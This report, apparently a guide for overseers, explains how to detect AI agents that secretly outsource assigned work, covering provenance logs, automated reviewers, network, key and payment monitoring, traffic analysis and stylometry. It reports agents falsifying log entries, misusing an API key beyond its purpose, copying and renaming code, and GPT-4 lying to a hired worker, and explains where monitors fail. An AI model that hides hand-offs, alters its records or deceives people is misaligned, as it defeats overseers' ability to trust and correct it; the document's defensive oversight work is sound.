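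Work from authorised subagents needs a different check. It usually reaches the main agent as a tool result, so the search labels it as tool-returned even when the delegation rule allowed it. The overseer should confirm that the subagent was on the approved list, then trace the passage again in the subagent's own log. Otherwise an approved subagent could pass its assignment to an outside model, and the main agent's record would show only that the subagent returned finished work.

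Unexplained passages can have harmless causes too. A program the agent wrote may have saved a table straight to disk, so the table never appeared in the trajectory. A person working on the same files may have added a paragraph. The label should prompt a search of the file history and not count as a finding in itself.

### What provenance systems record

Several research groups are building software that records the provenance of an agent's output, or where each part of it came from. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 71 works on this and related subjects in *From Agent Traces to Trust*. They distinguish three main ways to establish a link between two items in a record. The agent's software can log the link as it happens, as with a logged tool call; a person or model can infer it afterwards, for example by judging that a paragraph paraphrases a tool result; or the agent can declare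 it, for example in a disclosure form.

Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own declarations the weakest kind of evidence. They count its stated reasoning as a declaration, because a model may cite a passage it did not use or act on information it never mentions. An overseer who finds "I will write this section myself" in a trajectory should give it about as much weight as the same statement on a disclosure form.

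A log can show that a subagent sent a message, but not whether the message changed the result. Finding that out requires rerunning the job without the message or using a similar method. This matters when people dispute whether the outside help was substantive.

Ordinary records are also too coarse to link a claim to its source, since a typical agent records its tool calls and final answer but not which statement depends on which result. *TRACER* (2026) calls this the "provenance gap" and proposes a system that has the model record the source of each sentence as it writes. This could save an overseer much of the work of matching passages to sources. But because the model names its own sources, the overseer should check those links against the logs.

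In the survey, Wang and colleagues found no benchmark that tests the complete chain from evidence and tool results to the final answer and its later effects. They also found no reported protection against later changes to the record in the systems they reviewed, which is a serious gap for anyone who wants to use these records as evidence. They chose the works by following citations from 15 starting points, so they may have missed some systems.

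### Automated reviewers

Trajectories are often too long for people to read in full, so overseers tend to have another model review them. Recent experiments show that the result depends heavily on how much of the record that model receives.

A reviewer that sees only the finished work can tell us little about how the agent produced it. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in records from a simulated customer-support desk and showed a reviewing model only the customer's request and the final reply. For four types of fault that left the reply unchanged, the reviewer flagged between 34% and 76% of faulty runs. It flagged the corresponding fault-free runs at exactly the same rates because the text was identical. A test that used only faulty runs would have made the reviewer seem able to detect these faults.

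Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, found the same problem in a medical setting. Six models reviewed 416 trajectories of an agent working with patient records, each containing a planted error. When the models saw only the final answer, they could not detect errors that left it unchanged, and they wrongly flagged 56% of the correct trajectories. Adding the agent's reasoning did not improve their overall performance and made them worse at noticing misreported clinical values. Combining the models with a rule-based checker that could consult the full patient record worked best, catching 97% of the planted errors.

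The experiment most relevant to hand-offs is in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?* (Sheshanarayana and Goli, 2026). Seven models first reviewed agents' full trajectories, then reviewed versions in which some of the steps were replaced by a delegation and its returned result. In 30.9% of the cases they had first judged correctly, the reviewers now gave a wrong verdict or no usable one. Reviewers that answered directly tended to give wrong verdicts, while those that had to weigh the visible evidence first more often declined to decide. An overseer can handle a missing verdict more easily than a wrong one, because it shows that something is missing from the record.

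Sheshanarayana and Goli also hid steps inside combined operations and replaced earlier history with a brief marker. Across all three conditions, restoring the hidden steps recovered 85.5% of the lost judgements and spoiled only 5.2% of those that had survived. This is a good reason to agree before the job starts that subagent logs must be provided. If a reviewer receives only "subagent completed the analysis" and the finished text, using a stronger reviewing model may not make up for the missing steps.

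Even a full record can be hard for a model to follow. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) compared three people's majority verdicts on 200 cases from coding agents with the verdicts of three models. The models agreed strongly with people on narrower questions, such as which files an agent had read. They struggled to decide whether an agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking its actions through long logs from start to finish. Deciding whether an agent did its own work is similarly hard, unless the overseer first breaks the problem into questions about individual passages and calls.

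It is also risky to assume a reviewer will perform equally well on a new agent. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that a reviewer's error rates can depend on the trajectories it reads, so they generally don't carry over to other agents. It recommends having people audit a random sample for each agent, chosen with known probabilities.

These experiments tested clinical errors, customer-support faults and other kinds of misconduct, so none of their figures is a detection rate for covert hand-offs. An overseer can produce a more relevant figure by taking honest trajectories from the reference samples described earlier, replacing part of the work in each with another model's output, and measuring how often the reviewer flags the altered and the original versions. Ordinary software should do the passage matching and token counting, so that the reviewing model can review a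 short list of suspicious calls.

### Missing, paraphrased and altered records

Missing subagent logs are probably the most common obstacle. Some software keeps only a subagent's final message, and a subagent may start others whose records are stored elsewhere. Even in the Hugging Face incident, where OpenAI gave outside investigators more than a thousand transcripts, Wijk and colleagues reported that their data missed a small fraction of the relevant activity. If the log behind a passage is missing, the overseer should treat the passage's origin as unknown rather than credit it to the agent.

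Paraphrase is harder to deal with because even a complete record can mislead. Wang and colleagues point out that matching strings of text is not enough once an agent has summarised, reworded or combined its sources. Changing every eighth word removes every eight-word match. Renaming copied functions, as the Claude Opus 4.6 agent in PostTrainBench appears to have done, has a similar effect in code. A paraphrasing agent also writes the whole text itself, so its token count looks normal.

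If the agent has paraphrased the subcontractor's text, the overseer can still compare the order of the arguments, unusual examples, repeated mistakes or the structure of the code. These similarities are weaker evidence than exact matches, because two models may independently organise a routine task in the same way. If a tool returned a complete draft shortly before the agent began writing, and the agent's version makes the same points in the same order, the overseer has good reason to investigate even if few phrases match. If the subcontractor's text never entered the recorded trajectory, the overseer has almost nothing to compare the paraphrase with.

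Alteration is the most serious problem, because an agent that can edit its record can remove the evidence that every other check relies on. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) reports that most agents keep a simple log file that malicious tools or add-ons can overwrite. In the Hugging Face incident, Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries, all small in scale, in roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated.

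The software that runs the agent should log each model response, tool call and tool result to a separate system as it occurs, and the agent should have no credentials that let it change or delete entries there. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* recommends storage that is append-only (new entries can be added, but old ones cannot be changed) or that makes tampering evident. Token counts should come directly from the model provider, so that the overseer can check the log against a figure that did not pass through the agent's machine.

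Signatures can then protect the record from later changes, including changes by the company that operates the agent. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a system that packages the record of a session, signs it and adds a trusted timestamp. The system also enters the record in a Merkle log, which combines the digital fingerprints of many entries so that changes to old ones can be detected. Wang and colleagues found this kind of protection missing from the systems they surveyed.

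Complete logs may contain passwords, private files and customer data, so the overseer has to restrict who can read them. Deleting sensitive material can remove the passage that an investigator needs. Wang and colleagues suggest that it may be enough to sign only the structure and order of the entries, so an auditor could detect a deletion or rearrangement without seeing the contents.

As with delegation credentials, a valid signature does not make the signed record accurate. The separate system should therefore record what the model provider and the tools returned, not the agent's description of it. The log will still miss anything that bypasses the software, such as a download by a background program, which may appear only in network records.

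## Watching the routes to outside models and people

A hidden subcontractor has to receive the task and return the result to the agent. This exchange may not appear in the agent's own log, but it usually leaves a trace elsewhere, such as a network connection, the use of a password or key, a payment or a message. The overseer can record all of these where the agent can't access them. Ready-made products are a partial exception, because the agent sends nothing and only has to download a file.

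Universities have little evidence of this kind because they normally can't see what students buy or whom they message. An overseer can own every account an agent uses, so an employee working on a company's network is a closer human parallel than a student.

### The developer who outsourced his own job

The best-known case of covert outsourcing came to light through remote-login logs. A US critical infrastructure company had begun letting its developers work from home over a VPN, an encrypted connection. It noticed odd activity in the VPN logs and asked Verizon's security team to explain it, according to Verizon's report, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Log audit reveals developer outsourced his job to China*. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) reported that someone in China was logging in with a developer's credentials while the developer sat at his desk in the office.

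The company suspected hackers, but Verizon's investigators examined a copy of the developer's hard drive and found hundreds of invoices from a contractor in Shenyang. According to the extract in Stop the Cap! (2013), he had hired a Chinese firm to do his job for less than a fifth of his six-figure salary and had sent it his login token by courier. His performance reviews had named him the best developer in the building quarter after quarter.

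These details all come from Verizon, which did not name the employer. Verizon's original post was already unavailable when WGBH (2013) covered the story, but a Verizon investigator also discussed the case with ABC News (Kim, 2013, *US Software Developer Caught Outsourcing His Job to China*).

The quality of the code gave reviewers no reason to suspect anything. The company noticed only because the contractor had to log in to its network. If the developer had emailed the assignments to the contractor and pasted in the results, the VPN logs would have looked normal.

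An agent can usually do that, so the same check will catch fewer agents, but it still takes little effort to run. The overseer should give each agent its own credentials and look for any use of them from a machine the agent does not run on.

### Connections to outside models

Calls to another model are easiest to spot by their destination, which requires a list of the addresses that serve models. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, compiled one for a tool that looks for AI agents that employees run on Windows computers without approval. Of its 184 entries, only 50 are for model providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and the large cloud platforms. Another 29 are for companies that host downloadable models, 25 are for aggregators, which resell many companies' models through a single address, and seven are for relays, which pass requests to a model under an unrelated name. An agent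 can often switch between these routes by changing one setting, so an overseer who watches only for well-known providers will miss many calls.

The overseer can compare this list with the logs of a proxy, a server that all of the agent's outgoing traffic has to pass through. These logs record the time, destination and size of each connection, but Canale and Soulis point out that they do not identify the program that opened it. If the agent's own model and a forbidden helper come from the same provider, their traffic may look the same, so the overseer also needs the agent's machine to record which program made each call.

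Canale and Soulis also tested whether behaviour could replace a list of destinations. Agents tend to hold a connection to a remote service while running commands, but so does a lot of ordinary software. They built 12 simple agents and nine harmless programs. Three of the harmless programs were "behavioural twins", which copied an agent's behaviour but contacted something other than a model, such as a package index. Two rules based on behaviour alone flagged all three twins, along with a routine software installation. Their own tool, which also checks the destination, caught every agent in most runs and flagged none of the harmless programs. They caution that they used some of these cases to correct the tool, and that they tested it on a single computer.

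The tool was much less effective when its scans were badly timed. It takes a snapshot of the computer, normally once an hour, so it missed an agent that ran for five seconds and exited. Only 15 of 40 randomly timed scans caught another agent, which called a model every ten seconds and closed the connection after five seconds. Many providers share network addresses with unrelated websites, so the tool often had to identify them from the computer's temporary record of recently looked-up domain names. Those entries expired within five minutes, even if the connection stayed open longer.

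An overseer can avoid most of these problems by logging every connection and name lookup as it happens. They also have an easier job than a company searching its laptops for agents, because they already know which machine the agent is on.

### Keys and charges

An agent needs a key to call a paid model, and the provider records how the key is used. In PostTrainBench, GPT-5.1 Codex Max had an OpenAI key for scoring and used it to generate training data. If the overseer had issued that key for scoring alone, they could have checked the provider's record against the number of scoring runs.

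Suppose each scoring run makes 300 calls and the trajectory contains eight runs. The provider should have recorded about 2,400 calls, plus a few retries. If it recorded 2,800, the overseer has about 400 calls to explain. Response lengths may help explain them, since a call that scores an answer might return a few dozen tokens, while one that writes a training example might return several hundred.

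*RSIGym* (2026), an environment in which agents carry out AI research on a fixed budget, builds this kind of accounting into its services. Each service checks the agent's remaining budget before a paid call, then records the cost. When the money runs out, the agent can make no more paid calls, and any training run in progress stops. An overseer could add each call's purpose to these records and check it against the delegation rule.

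An unexplained charge on the overseer's bill is fairly strong evidence of a handoff, because the record comes from the provider and the agent can't easily alter it. A bill with no such charge is much weaker evidence that the agent did the work itself, since it may have used a free chatbot or a key it found in someone else's files, and the overseer wouldn't be billed for either.

### Recognising a model from encrypted traffic

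Encryption hides the contents of a connection, but an observer can still see the size, direction and timing of its packets, the small units in which data travels. Language models tend to send their answers piece by piece as they generate them, so the pattern of packets depends partly on how fast the model runs and how it words its answers.

Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, measured how much these patterns reveal. They sent 60 prompts to each of ten downloadable models 100 times, giving 60,000 encrypted exchanges, and trained a classifier to identify the model from the packets alone. Its balanced accuracy, the average share of each model's exchanges that it identified correctly, was 97.7%, compared with 10% for random guessing.

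Most of the useful information was in bursts, or runs of packets travelling in the same direction. In a smaller analysis, burst measurements alone gave 94.2% accuracy, compared with 95.7% for all measurements. The classifier could even distinguish two models built from the same base model. With 20 models instead of ten, accuracy was still 92.2%.

These conditions were easier than those an overseer would face. The researchers ran the models themselves, and every exchange came from a model on the classifier's list. The classifier never had to tell an exchange with a model from a software download or a web search, or to recognise a model that was not in its training data. Adding instructions before and after each prompt also cut its accuracy from 93.2% to 69.5%, and changing the setting that controls the randomness of a model's answers cut it to between 75.0% and 88.8%.

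*Whisper Leak* (2025) used a test closer to an overseer's problem, in which a classifier has to pick out one topic from a large background. The study used 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, holding back 20 for testing, and a background of 11,716 unrelated questions. An overseer could train a similar classifier on rewordings of the assignment to find out whether the agent had sent it to a model. But the study's background consisted entirely of questions to a model, so the test leaves out the ordinary traffic that makes up much of an agent's work.

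An overseer who controls the agent's machine can route its traffic through a proxy that decrypts it, then search outgoing messages for distinctive phrases from the assignment. This usually works better than packet analysis, which is mainly useful when decryption is impossible and even then can only suggest which connections to investigate.

### Helpers that network records miss

A model running on the agent's own machine produces no outside traffic while it works, but the overseer may still be able to find its download, since model files are often several gigabytes. Canale and Soulis's tool also checks for programs that load the software libraries used to run models, and for the local ports (numbered connection points within the computer) that such programs commonly use. These checks can fail if the agent starts a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside the real one), because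 the tool could not detect an agent inside one.

A helper behind a permitted service is harder to find because the connection is allowed. An approved aggregator may offer hundreds of models, so the overseer has to check which one the agent requested. Another agent can also pick up the assignment from a shared folder or code repository and leave the finished work there. Agents in the Hugging Face incident used their message board in a similar way.

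The overseer may be able to get records from the permitted service, such as the model named in each request or the account that edited a shared file. If the service keeps no such records, an overseer who approves it accepts that the agent could get help through it.

### Services through which agents hire people

Agents can now hire people through services built for the purpose, the most prominent of which is RentAHuman, opened on 1 February 2026. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertises more than 787,000 profiles. Agents can connect to the site directly through software, and it holds each payment until the customer approves the work. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, the jobs are tasks that AI cannot do itself, such as making deliveries or attending events, and workers receive cryptocurrency.

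The number of profiles is a poor measure of how much work agents buy. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), published two weeks after the launch, a reporter looked for work on the site for two days and earned nothing. The company has since described live deployments, including data collection and an AI-managed laundromat, in its profile on the website of the start-up investor Y Combinator. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that the agent doing the hiring is usually working for a company or a developer. Much of this activity may therefore be what the agent's owner asked for.

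For covert hand-offs, ordinary freelance sites may matter more, because they already sell the writing and programming that people assign to agents. Some markets also let agents buy work from other agents. Ramesh (2026), in *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other*, describes one where software settles very small payments and builds a reputation without human involvement. Such purchases might never appear on a bank statement.

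FrontierML, a benchmark that Induction Labs published on 13 October 2026, offers some evidence that an agent would gain from spending money. It gives agents 21 machine-learning tasks, a 12-hour session on a basic computer, and $10, $50 or $200 to spend on each task. On the smallest budget, Claude Opus 5.5 had a score of 45.4, which rose to 52.4 on the middle budget and 58.8 on the largest, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026). Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 481* that a human researcher scored 56 with $10 and 66.1 with $200. The benefit was smaller for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, which rose from 25.5 to 29.6.

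The agents had permission when they bought computing power, data and the use of other models. The results are therefore evidence that a strong agent can use purchased help to improve its work, but not that it would do so secretly. The agents could not hire people, though Induction Labs lists marketplaces for human workers as a possible addition.

Agents did much worse with money in a less structured experiment. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that were each given $300 and a computer and told to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, they had together spent about $360 on real-world transactions and earned nothing. One had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done. FrontierML's agents had a defined task and sample data to check their progress, which may explain much of the difference. An agent doing assigned work is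 often in a similar position to FrontierML's agents, so its overseer should assume that it could spend money usefully.

### Payments, accounts and working hours

To hire a person, an agent normally needs an account on a marketplace, a way to pay, and somewhere to exchange messages and files. The overseer should give the agent a separate card or wallet with a low limit and match each payment to a permitted purchase. They should also check its inbox for registration emails, identity checks, job offers and invoices. If a person helps for free, such as by answering a forum question, there will be messages but no payment.

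Timing can help too. An agent that writes most files within minutes might send a message, do nothing for five hours, and then submit a finished report. A person could have done the work, but a slow training run or a queue for a processor could also explain the delay. Agents also sometimes choose to wait. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, almost every agent chose to sleep for most of the time, and one slept for more than 40 hours straight. A delay becomes suspicious when the record shows no running job and finished work then arrives from outside.

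Over a longer period, the overseer can check whether results arrive only during office hours. A 40-hour working week covers about 24% of all hours, so the chance that five results arriving at random times would all fall within a particular week's working hours is about 1 in 1,300. This figure overstates the evidence if the overseer chooses the best-fitting time zone after seeing the results. Many agents also work only when their users are awake, so the overseer should compare the arrival times with when people assigned the tasks.

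According to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025), the US Securities and Exchange Commission and federal prosecutors in New York filed parallel actions against Albert Saniger, founder of the shopping app Nate, on 9 April 2025. They alleged that he had misled investors by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when contract workers abroad were processing them by hand. The indictment put the app's automation rate at "effectively zero", according to Inside Retail's *Nate CEO charged with fraud, used human workers instead of AI*.

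The alleged operation depended on hundreds of people at a call centre in the Philippines, and Saniger allegedly told employees to keep it secret. When a deadly storm struck the country in October 2021, Nate opened another call centre in Romania, according to a CBS News report on the indictment. Most of this evidence was inside the company, in its staffing and its instructions to employees. A customer who received the right purchase would have had little evidence of the human work, except perhaps delays that matched working shifts or the storm. An overseer who buys an agent as a service has similarly little evidence, and may need a contractual right to inspect how the provider does the work.

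OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 describes an early example of a model enlisting a person. In a 2023 test, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, examined whether the model could acquire resources and carry out tasks. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a marketplace for odd jobs, for help solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated programs. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model reasoned that it should not reveal that it was, then replied that it had a vision impairment.

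The testers learned of the deception because they could read both the messages and the model's reasoning. GPT-4 deceived the worker rather than its overseers, so this was not a covert hand-off. But the messages were valuable evidence, and overseers can keep the same kind of record by requiring all contact with outsiders to go through an account the overseers control. They may also be able to ask a hired worker what the agent requested. The worker may even come forward unasked, as the unpaid course taker at Indiana University of Pennsylvania did.

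### Approved connections or later inspection

An overseer can allow only the connections on an approved list, or allow all connections and inspect the records later. The approved list is better for confidential work, because inspecting the records won't recover source code that the agent has already sent to another company. The list also leaves a shorter log to read, and a blocked call to an outside model is a reason to look more closely.

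Canale and Soulis prefer to inform users rather than block them, partly because blocking without good monitoring pushes people towards less visible channels. This is a sensible worry about employees, who can switch to their own phones and home computers. It applies less to agents on isolated machines because they have fewer alternatives, although the agents in the July 2026 incident did find a way to communicate.

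An approved list does little to hinder useful work when the overseer supplies all the material, as in the file reviews that Smyth and colleagues studied. It would be a much greater hindrance in PostTrainBench or FrontierML, where part of the task is to find good data and methods, and nobody can list every useful source in advance. An agent that cannot download an ordinary software package may waste hours, and the known cases suggest that agents are most likely to break rules after repeated failures. An overseer can estimate the list's effect by running the same reference tasks with and without it, comparing the results, and counting the legitimate requests it blocked.

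On research tasks, agents usually need to read from many sites but send substantial text to only a few, so the overseer can leave reading fairly open and require approval for uploads, messages, new accounts and payments. This won't stop every handoff, because a short assignment can fit inside a search query and a ready-made product arrives as an ordinary download. Comparing downloads with the digital fingerprints collected before the job helps with the second problem.

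The approved list is worth its drawbacks for tests of ability and work with confidential material. For open-ended work, it is probably better to log everything and send an immediate alert when the agent first contacts a known model service, opens an account or pays someone new. The overseer can then ask about the contact while the job is still running and the records are complete.

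## Comparing the output with the agent's usual style

If the work records are incomplete and the network logs show nothing unusual, the overseer can still examine the finished text. Language models have writing habits, as people do, so a report written by another model or person may differ measurably from the agent's other work. Stylometry measures these habits to judge who produced a text. It doesn't require access to the agent's machine, but it only works on prose and code, so it wouldn't have helped in PostTrainBench, where the agents submitted trained models.

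### How stylometry works

Writers constantly choose between phrases that mean the same thing. *Detecting Contract Cheating via Stylometric Methods* (Juola, 2017) gives the example of a fork that one person describes as "to" the left of a plate and another as "on" the left. Most of these choices are habits, and enough of them together can distinguish one writer from another.

Analysts turn the habits into features they can count. The classic features are function words, such as "the", "of" and "but". They appear in every text, depend little on its topic and are hard for a writer to control consistently, according to *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026). Analysts also commonly count punctuation marks and short sequences of characters, which capture spelling and word endings. In code, they can measure layout, such as indentation, line length and the number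 of comments.

The next step is to combine the features into a distance between two texts. A standard measure is Burrows's Delta, which *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose* (2026) defines as the mean of the absolute differences between z-scores. A word's z-score is how many standard deviations a text's rate of using the word is above or below the average for a comparison collection. The average cancels out when one z-score is subtracted from another, so each difference is just the difference between the two texts' rates divided by the standard deviation.

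Here is an invented example with three words, counted per 1,000 words of text:

| Word | Agent's usual rate | Rate in submitted report | Standard deviation | Difference in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 65 | 55 | 5 | 2.0 |
| and | 26 | 30 | 4 | 1.0 |
| but | 5 | 3.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

Delta is (2.0 + 1.0 + 1.5) / 3 = 1.5. Dividing by the standard deviation stops very common words from dominating the result. The rate for "but" differs by only 1.5 words per thousand, which is a lot for such a rare word. Real analyses use far more words, often 100 or more.

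To interpret a distance of 1.5, the overseer needs to know how much the agent's honest work varies. Suppose 297 of 300 honest reports have a distance of 1.1 or less from the agent's usual rates. A threshold of 1.1 would then wrongly flag about 1% of honest reports, and the submitted report, at 1.5, would be well above it.

This is verification, which means checking whether a particular author wrote a text, while attribution means choosing the most likely author from several candidates. If another model's usual rates for the three words were 57, 30 and 3.2, its distance from the report would be only 0.23, making it a much better candidate than the agent. It might still be the wrong one, because the true author may not be among the candidates.

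The best-known attribution study concerned the *Federalist Papers*, a set of political essays from the 1780s. Juola recounts how two statisticians found that Alexander Hamilton never used "whilst" and James Madison never used "while". The disputed essays used only "whilst", which suggested that Madison wrote them. The search for Bitcoin's unknown inventor provides an example of verification. *Newsweek* named Dorian Nakamoto as the inventor in 2014, but an analysis for *Forbes* found that his writing differed from the inventor's. This was evidence against Nakamoto, but it did not identify the inventor.

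An overseer usually needs verification, which is harder than choosing from a list of candidates, because a hidden subcontractor could be almost any model or person. According to a 2009 survey summarised in *Syntactic Patterns and Stylistic Functions in Narrative Prose*, attribution was broadly solved when the list of candidates was complete and there was plenty of text from each, but was much harder when the author might be missing from the list, the genre changed or the text was very short.

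### Style comparison in schools and universities

Markers can compare styles by eye, but they miss many bought essays. *Detection of Online Contract Cheating Through Stylometry* (Ison, 2020) describes a British study in which ten people marked two bought essays without knowing what the study was about. None of them noticed a problem, though they had no earlier work to compare the essays with.

Software that compares an assignment with the student's previous work helps markers a little. Turnitin, a company whose software universities use to find copied text, funded a trial of an early version of its Authorship Investigate tool. Twenty-four experienced markers each judged 20 assignments, including six that the researchers had bought from cheating sites. The markers caught 48% of the bought assignments unaided and 59% after reading the tool's report. False accusations did not change significantly.

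Ison tested three free programs on their own, using blocks of about 500 words from articles in an aviation journal. The programs had to distinguish one known author's writing from other people's. Average accuracy ranged from 33% for Signature, when it compared single documents, to 88.9% for the best version of JStylo.

These figures are less informative than they look. Signature's score was the share of its five statistical tests that found a difference, so it can't be compared with a share of correct verdicts. The third program, JGAAP, scored at most 25% on one task until Ison changed its settings, partly to use Burrows's Delta. It then scored 87.5%, but settings chosen after seeing the results may not work as well on new cases. The texts were also by published academics writing for one journal, so they were probably more consistent than student essays.

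A Danish project, *Detecting Ghostwriters in High Schools* (Stavngaard, Sørensen and colleagues, 2019), had far more data, with 131,095 essays by 10,095 real students. The researchers trained a neural network to judge whether two essays had the same author. To check a new essay, they compared it with each of the student's earlier essays and combined the results. In half of the test cases the new essay was the student's own, and in the other half it was by another randomly chosen student.

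The system was right in 87.5% of cases and caught 89.6% of the swapped essays. Stavngaard and colleagues also report a "false accusation rate" of 14.1%, which is the share of accusations that were wrong. The results imply that the system flagged about 15% of honest essays. A stricter setting flagged about 10% of honest essays and caught 82.5% of the swapped ones. Burrows's Delta, using 150 words, was right in only 67.7% of cases.

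Even at the stricter setting, the system would wrongly flag one honest student in ten, and a much larger share of its flags would be wrong in a real school, where ghostwriting is much rarer than in the test. The test may also have been too easy, since the "ghostwriters" were other students who were not trying to imitate anyone. Stavngaard and colleagues recommend using the system only to warn teachers.

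### Why students are hard to compare with themselves

Lorenzen, Hjuler and Alstrup (2019), in *Investigating Writing Style Development in High School*, studied the same Danish essays and found that over three years, students' work became steadily less similar to their first essays. An old reference sample can therefore make a student's progress look like a change of author. The ghostwriter detector worked best when it gave a recent essay about 3.3 times the weight of one written a year earlier.

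The type of assignment also affects style. In *Forensic Assignment Stylometry*, Crockett imagines a student who submits a technical report and two essays, one of which was bought. Some methods would group the two essays because they are both essays, while others would group the report with the essay the student wrote. An investigator with only the three texts could not tell which grouping reflected authorship. Students on the same course also answer the same question after hearing the same lectures, which makes their work more alike.

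Crockett had tested these methods on a real case in *Stylometric Comparison of Professionally Ghost-Written and Student-Written Assignments*, written with Best. The case began with a police tip that a student had made a series of payments to an essay mill. A university investigation identified eight of the student's 20 assignments as ghostwritten, mostly from names and codes in the files. Crockett and Best then grouped all 20 by the frequency of words and word pairs. Three assignments from the same essay mill were grouped with a fourth of unknown origin, which suggests that the mill had a house style and had also supplied the fourth.

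Other groups were harder to interpret. Drafts and final versions of the student's bachelor's and master's dissertations grouped together, which could mean that one ghostwriter produced them all or that dissertations resemble each other. When Crockett later analysed the portfolio by how rare its words were, the main groups remained but some assignments changed groups. Crockett therefore treats stylometry as "evidence, not proof", and as a way to decide what to investigate.

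Looking for signs of commercial writing in general can avoid the problem of changing styles. In *Marker Detection of Contract Cheating*, Popoola collected 508 commercial and 12,347 student essays from the internet and built a statistical model that classified business, law and nursing essays with 82% accuracy. The commercial essays tended to be formal, repetitive and padded. A marker could look for these traits without having any of the student's earlier work, but an honest student may write that way too.

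### Telling language models apart by their prose

Language models are easier to tell apart than students when the test conditions resemble those in training. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each of five chat models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. It identified the source of new responses 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. Accuracy rose with response length but began to level off at 256 tokens, or roughly 190 words.

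Simple instructions did little to hide the differences between models. With four smaller models, the classifier's accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0% when the models had to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, and to 91.4% when they had to avoid lists, bold text and other formatting. Shuffling the words of each response had little effect, so a model's word choice must provide much of the evidence.

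Accuracy also stayed above 90% after another model rephrased or translated the responses. In that experiment, an outside model rewrote the text from every source, so its habits didn't help tell them apart. But an agent that rewrites a subcontractor's draft adds its own habits, which the overseer expects to find, so the result is weaker evidence that an overseer could detect the handoff.

New model versions cause more trouble than new topics. In *Who's Behind the Text?*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested a method called ATLAS on texts of 90 to 220 words from five model families. ATLAS adapts a language model to predict text from each family, then checks which adaptation best predicts each token of the disputed text. It limits each token's influence so that a few odd words can't decide the result.

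ATLAS identified the right family 99.7% of the time under familiar conditions. Accuracy was 98.0% when the models received different instructions and the text was of two new kinds, patents and answers from a question-and-answer site. It fell to 84.3% on newer versions of the models, and to 74.3% when both the version and the kind of text were new. The next-best method scored 65.3% in that test. An overseer should therefore collect new reference samples whenever the provider updates the model.

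### Telling agents apart by their code

Models also have recognisable coding habits. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) used 32,000 C programs written by eight models. Its classifier was 95.4% accurate at identifying which of five models wrote a program, and 97.6% accurate at distinguishing the closely related GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o. *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript* (2025) reports nearly 90% accuracy among 20 models, but warns that attribution may become harder if models' coding styles converge.

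Studies of real projects at first seemed equally encouraging. *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (Ghaleb, 2026) analysed 33,580 pull requests (proposed changes to a software project) from five coding agents. It identified the agent with an F1 score of 97.2%, using 41 features of the code, its description and the commit messages (short notes that accompany each saved change). F1 combines the share of identifications that are correct with the share of cases found, and a perfect score is 100%, or 1.

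In a follow-up, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026), the writing around the code identified agents much better than the code itself. After removing the agents' names, links and standard signatures, Ghaleb obtained an F1 score of 0.89 from descriptions and commit messages, but only 0.59 from the code. GitHub Copilot opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan", while OpenAI's Codex wrote very short commit messages. Ghaleb suggests that agents trained to write conventional code differ more in how they describe it. The surrounding project may also determine much of the code's style, which would help explain why the classifiers did better on standalone programs.

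This is a serious problem for detecting hand-offs because an agent can get the code from a subcontractor and write the description and commit messages itself. The pull request will then carry the agent's usual signature. An overseer should compare the code separately, even though code provides weaker evidence.

The system's F1 score, averaged equally across the five agents, also fell from about 0.81 to 0.74 on projects it had not seen and to 0.75 on later pull requests. Ghaleb also tested whether the system could detect work by an agent missing from its training data, which is closer to the overseer's problem. Given a random pull request from an unseen agent and one from a known agent, it would rate the unseen agent's as less familiar about 84% of the time. Ghaleb considers this good enough to select work for review, but not to decide who wrote it.

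### When the subcontractor is a person

If an agent hires a person to write a report, the overseer can check whether the text looks human. Earlier studies cited in *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) found that people were often only slightly better than chance at telling human text from machine text. Software is now far better. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) compared general-purpose models with trained detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 collections. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each recognised 97% of fully machine-written texts. Of 9,687 human texts in English, Gemini wrongly labelled one as machine-written and Pangram none.

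Desai and colleagues were mainly concerned with false accusations against human writers. An overseer has to worry about machine-written text being mistaken for human work, because an agent's honest work is machine-written. The detector made almost no errors on human texts, so the overseer would almost never miss unedited human work of the kinds tested. But if the detector misses 3% of machine-written texts, about 30 of every 1,000 honest reports would look human. The overseer should measure this rate on the agent's own work before acting on a result.

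The detector can't identify a human subcontractor who used a chatbot to write the report, and it does much worse if the agent rewrites the person's draft. In a smaller sample that included human texts reworked by AI, the leading models labelled those texts as machine-written about four times in five. An overseer relying on those labels would miss the human subcontractor.

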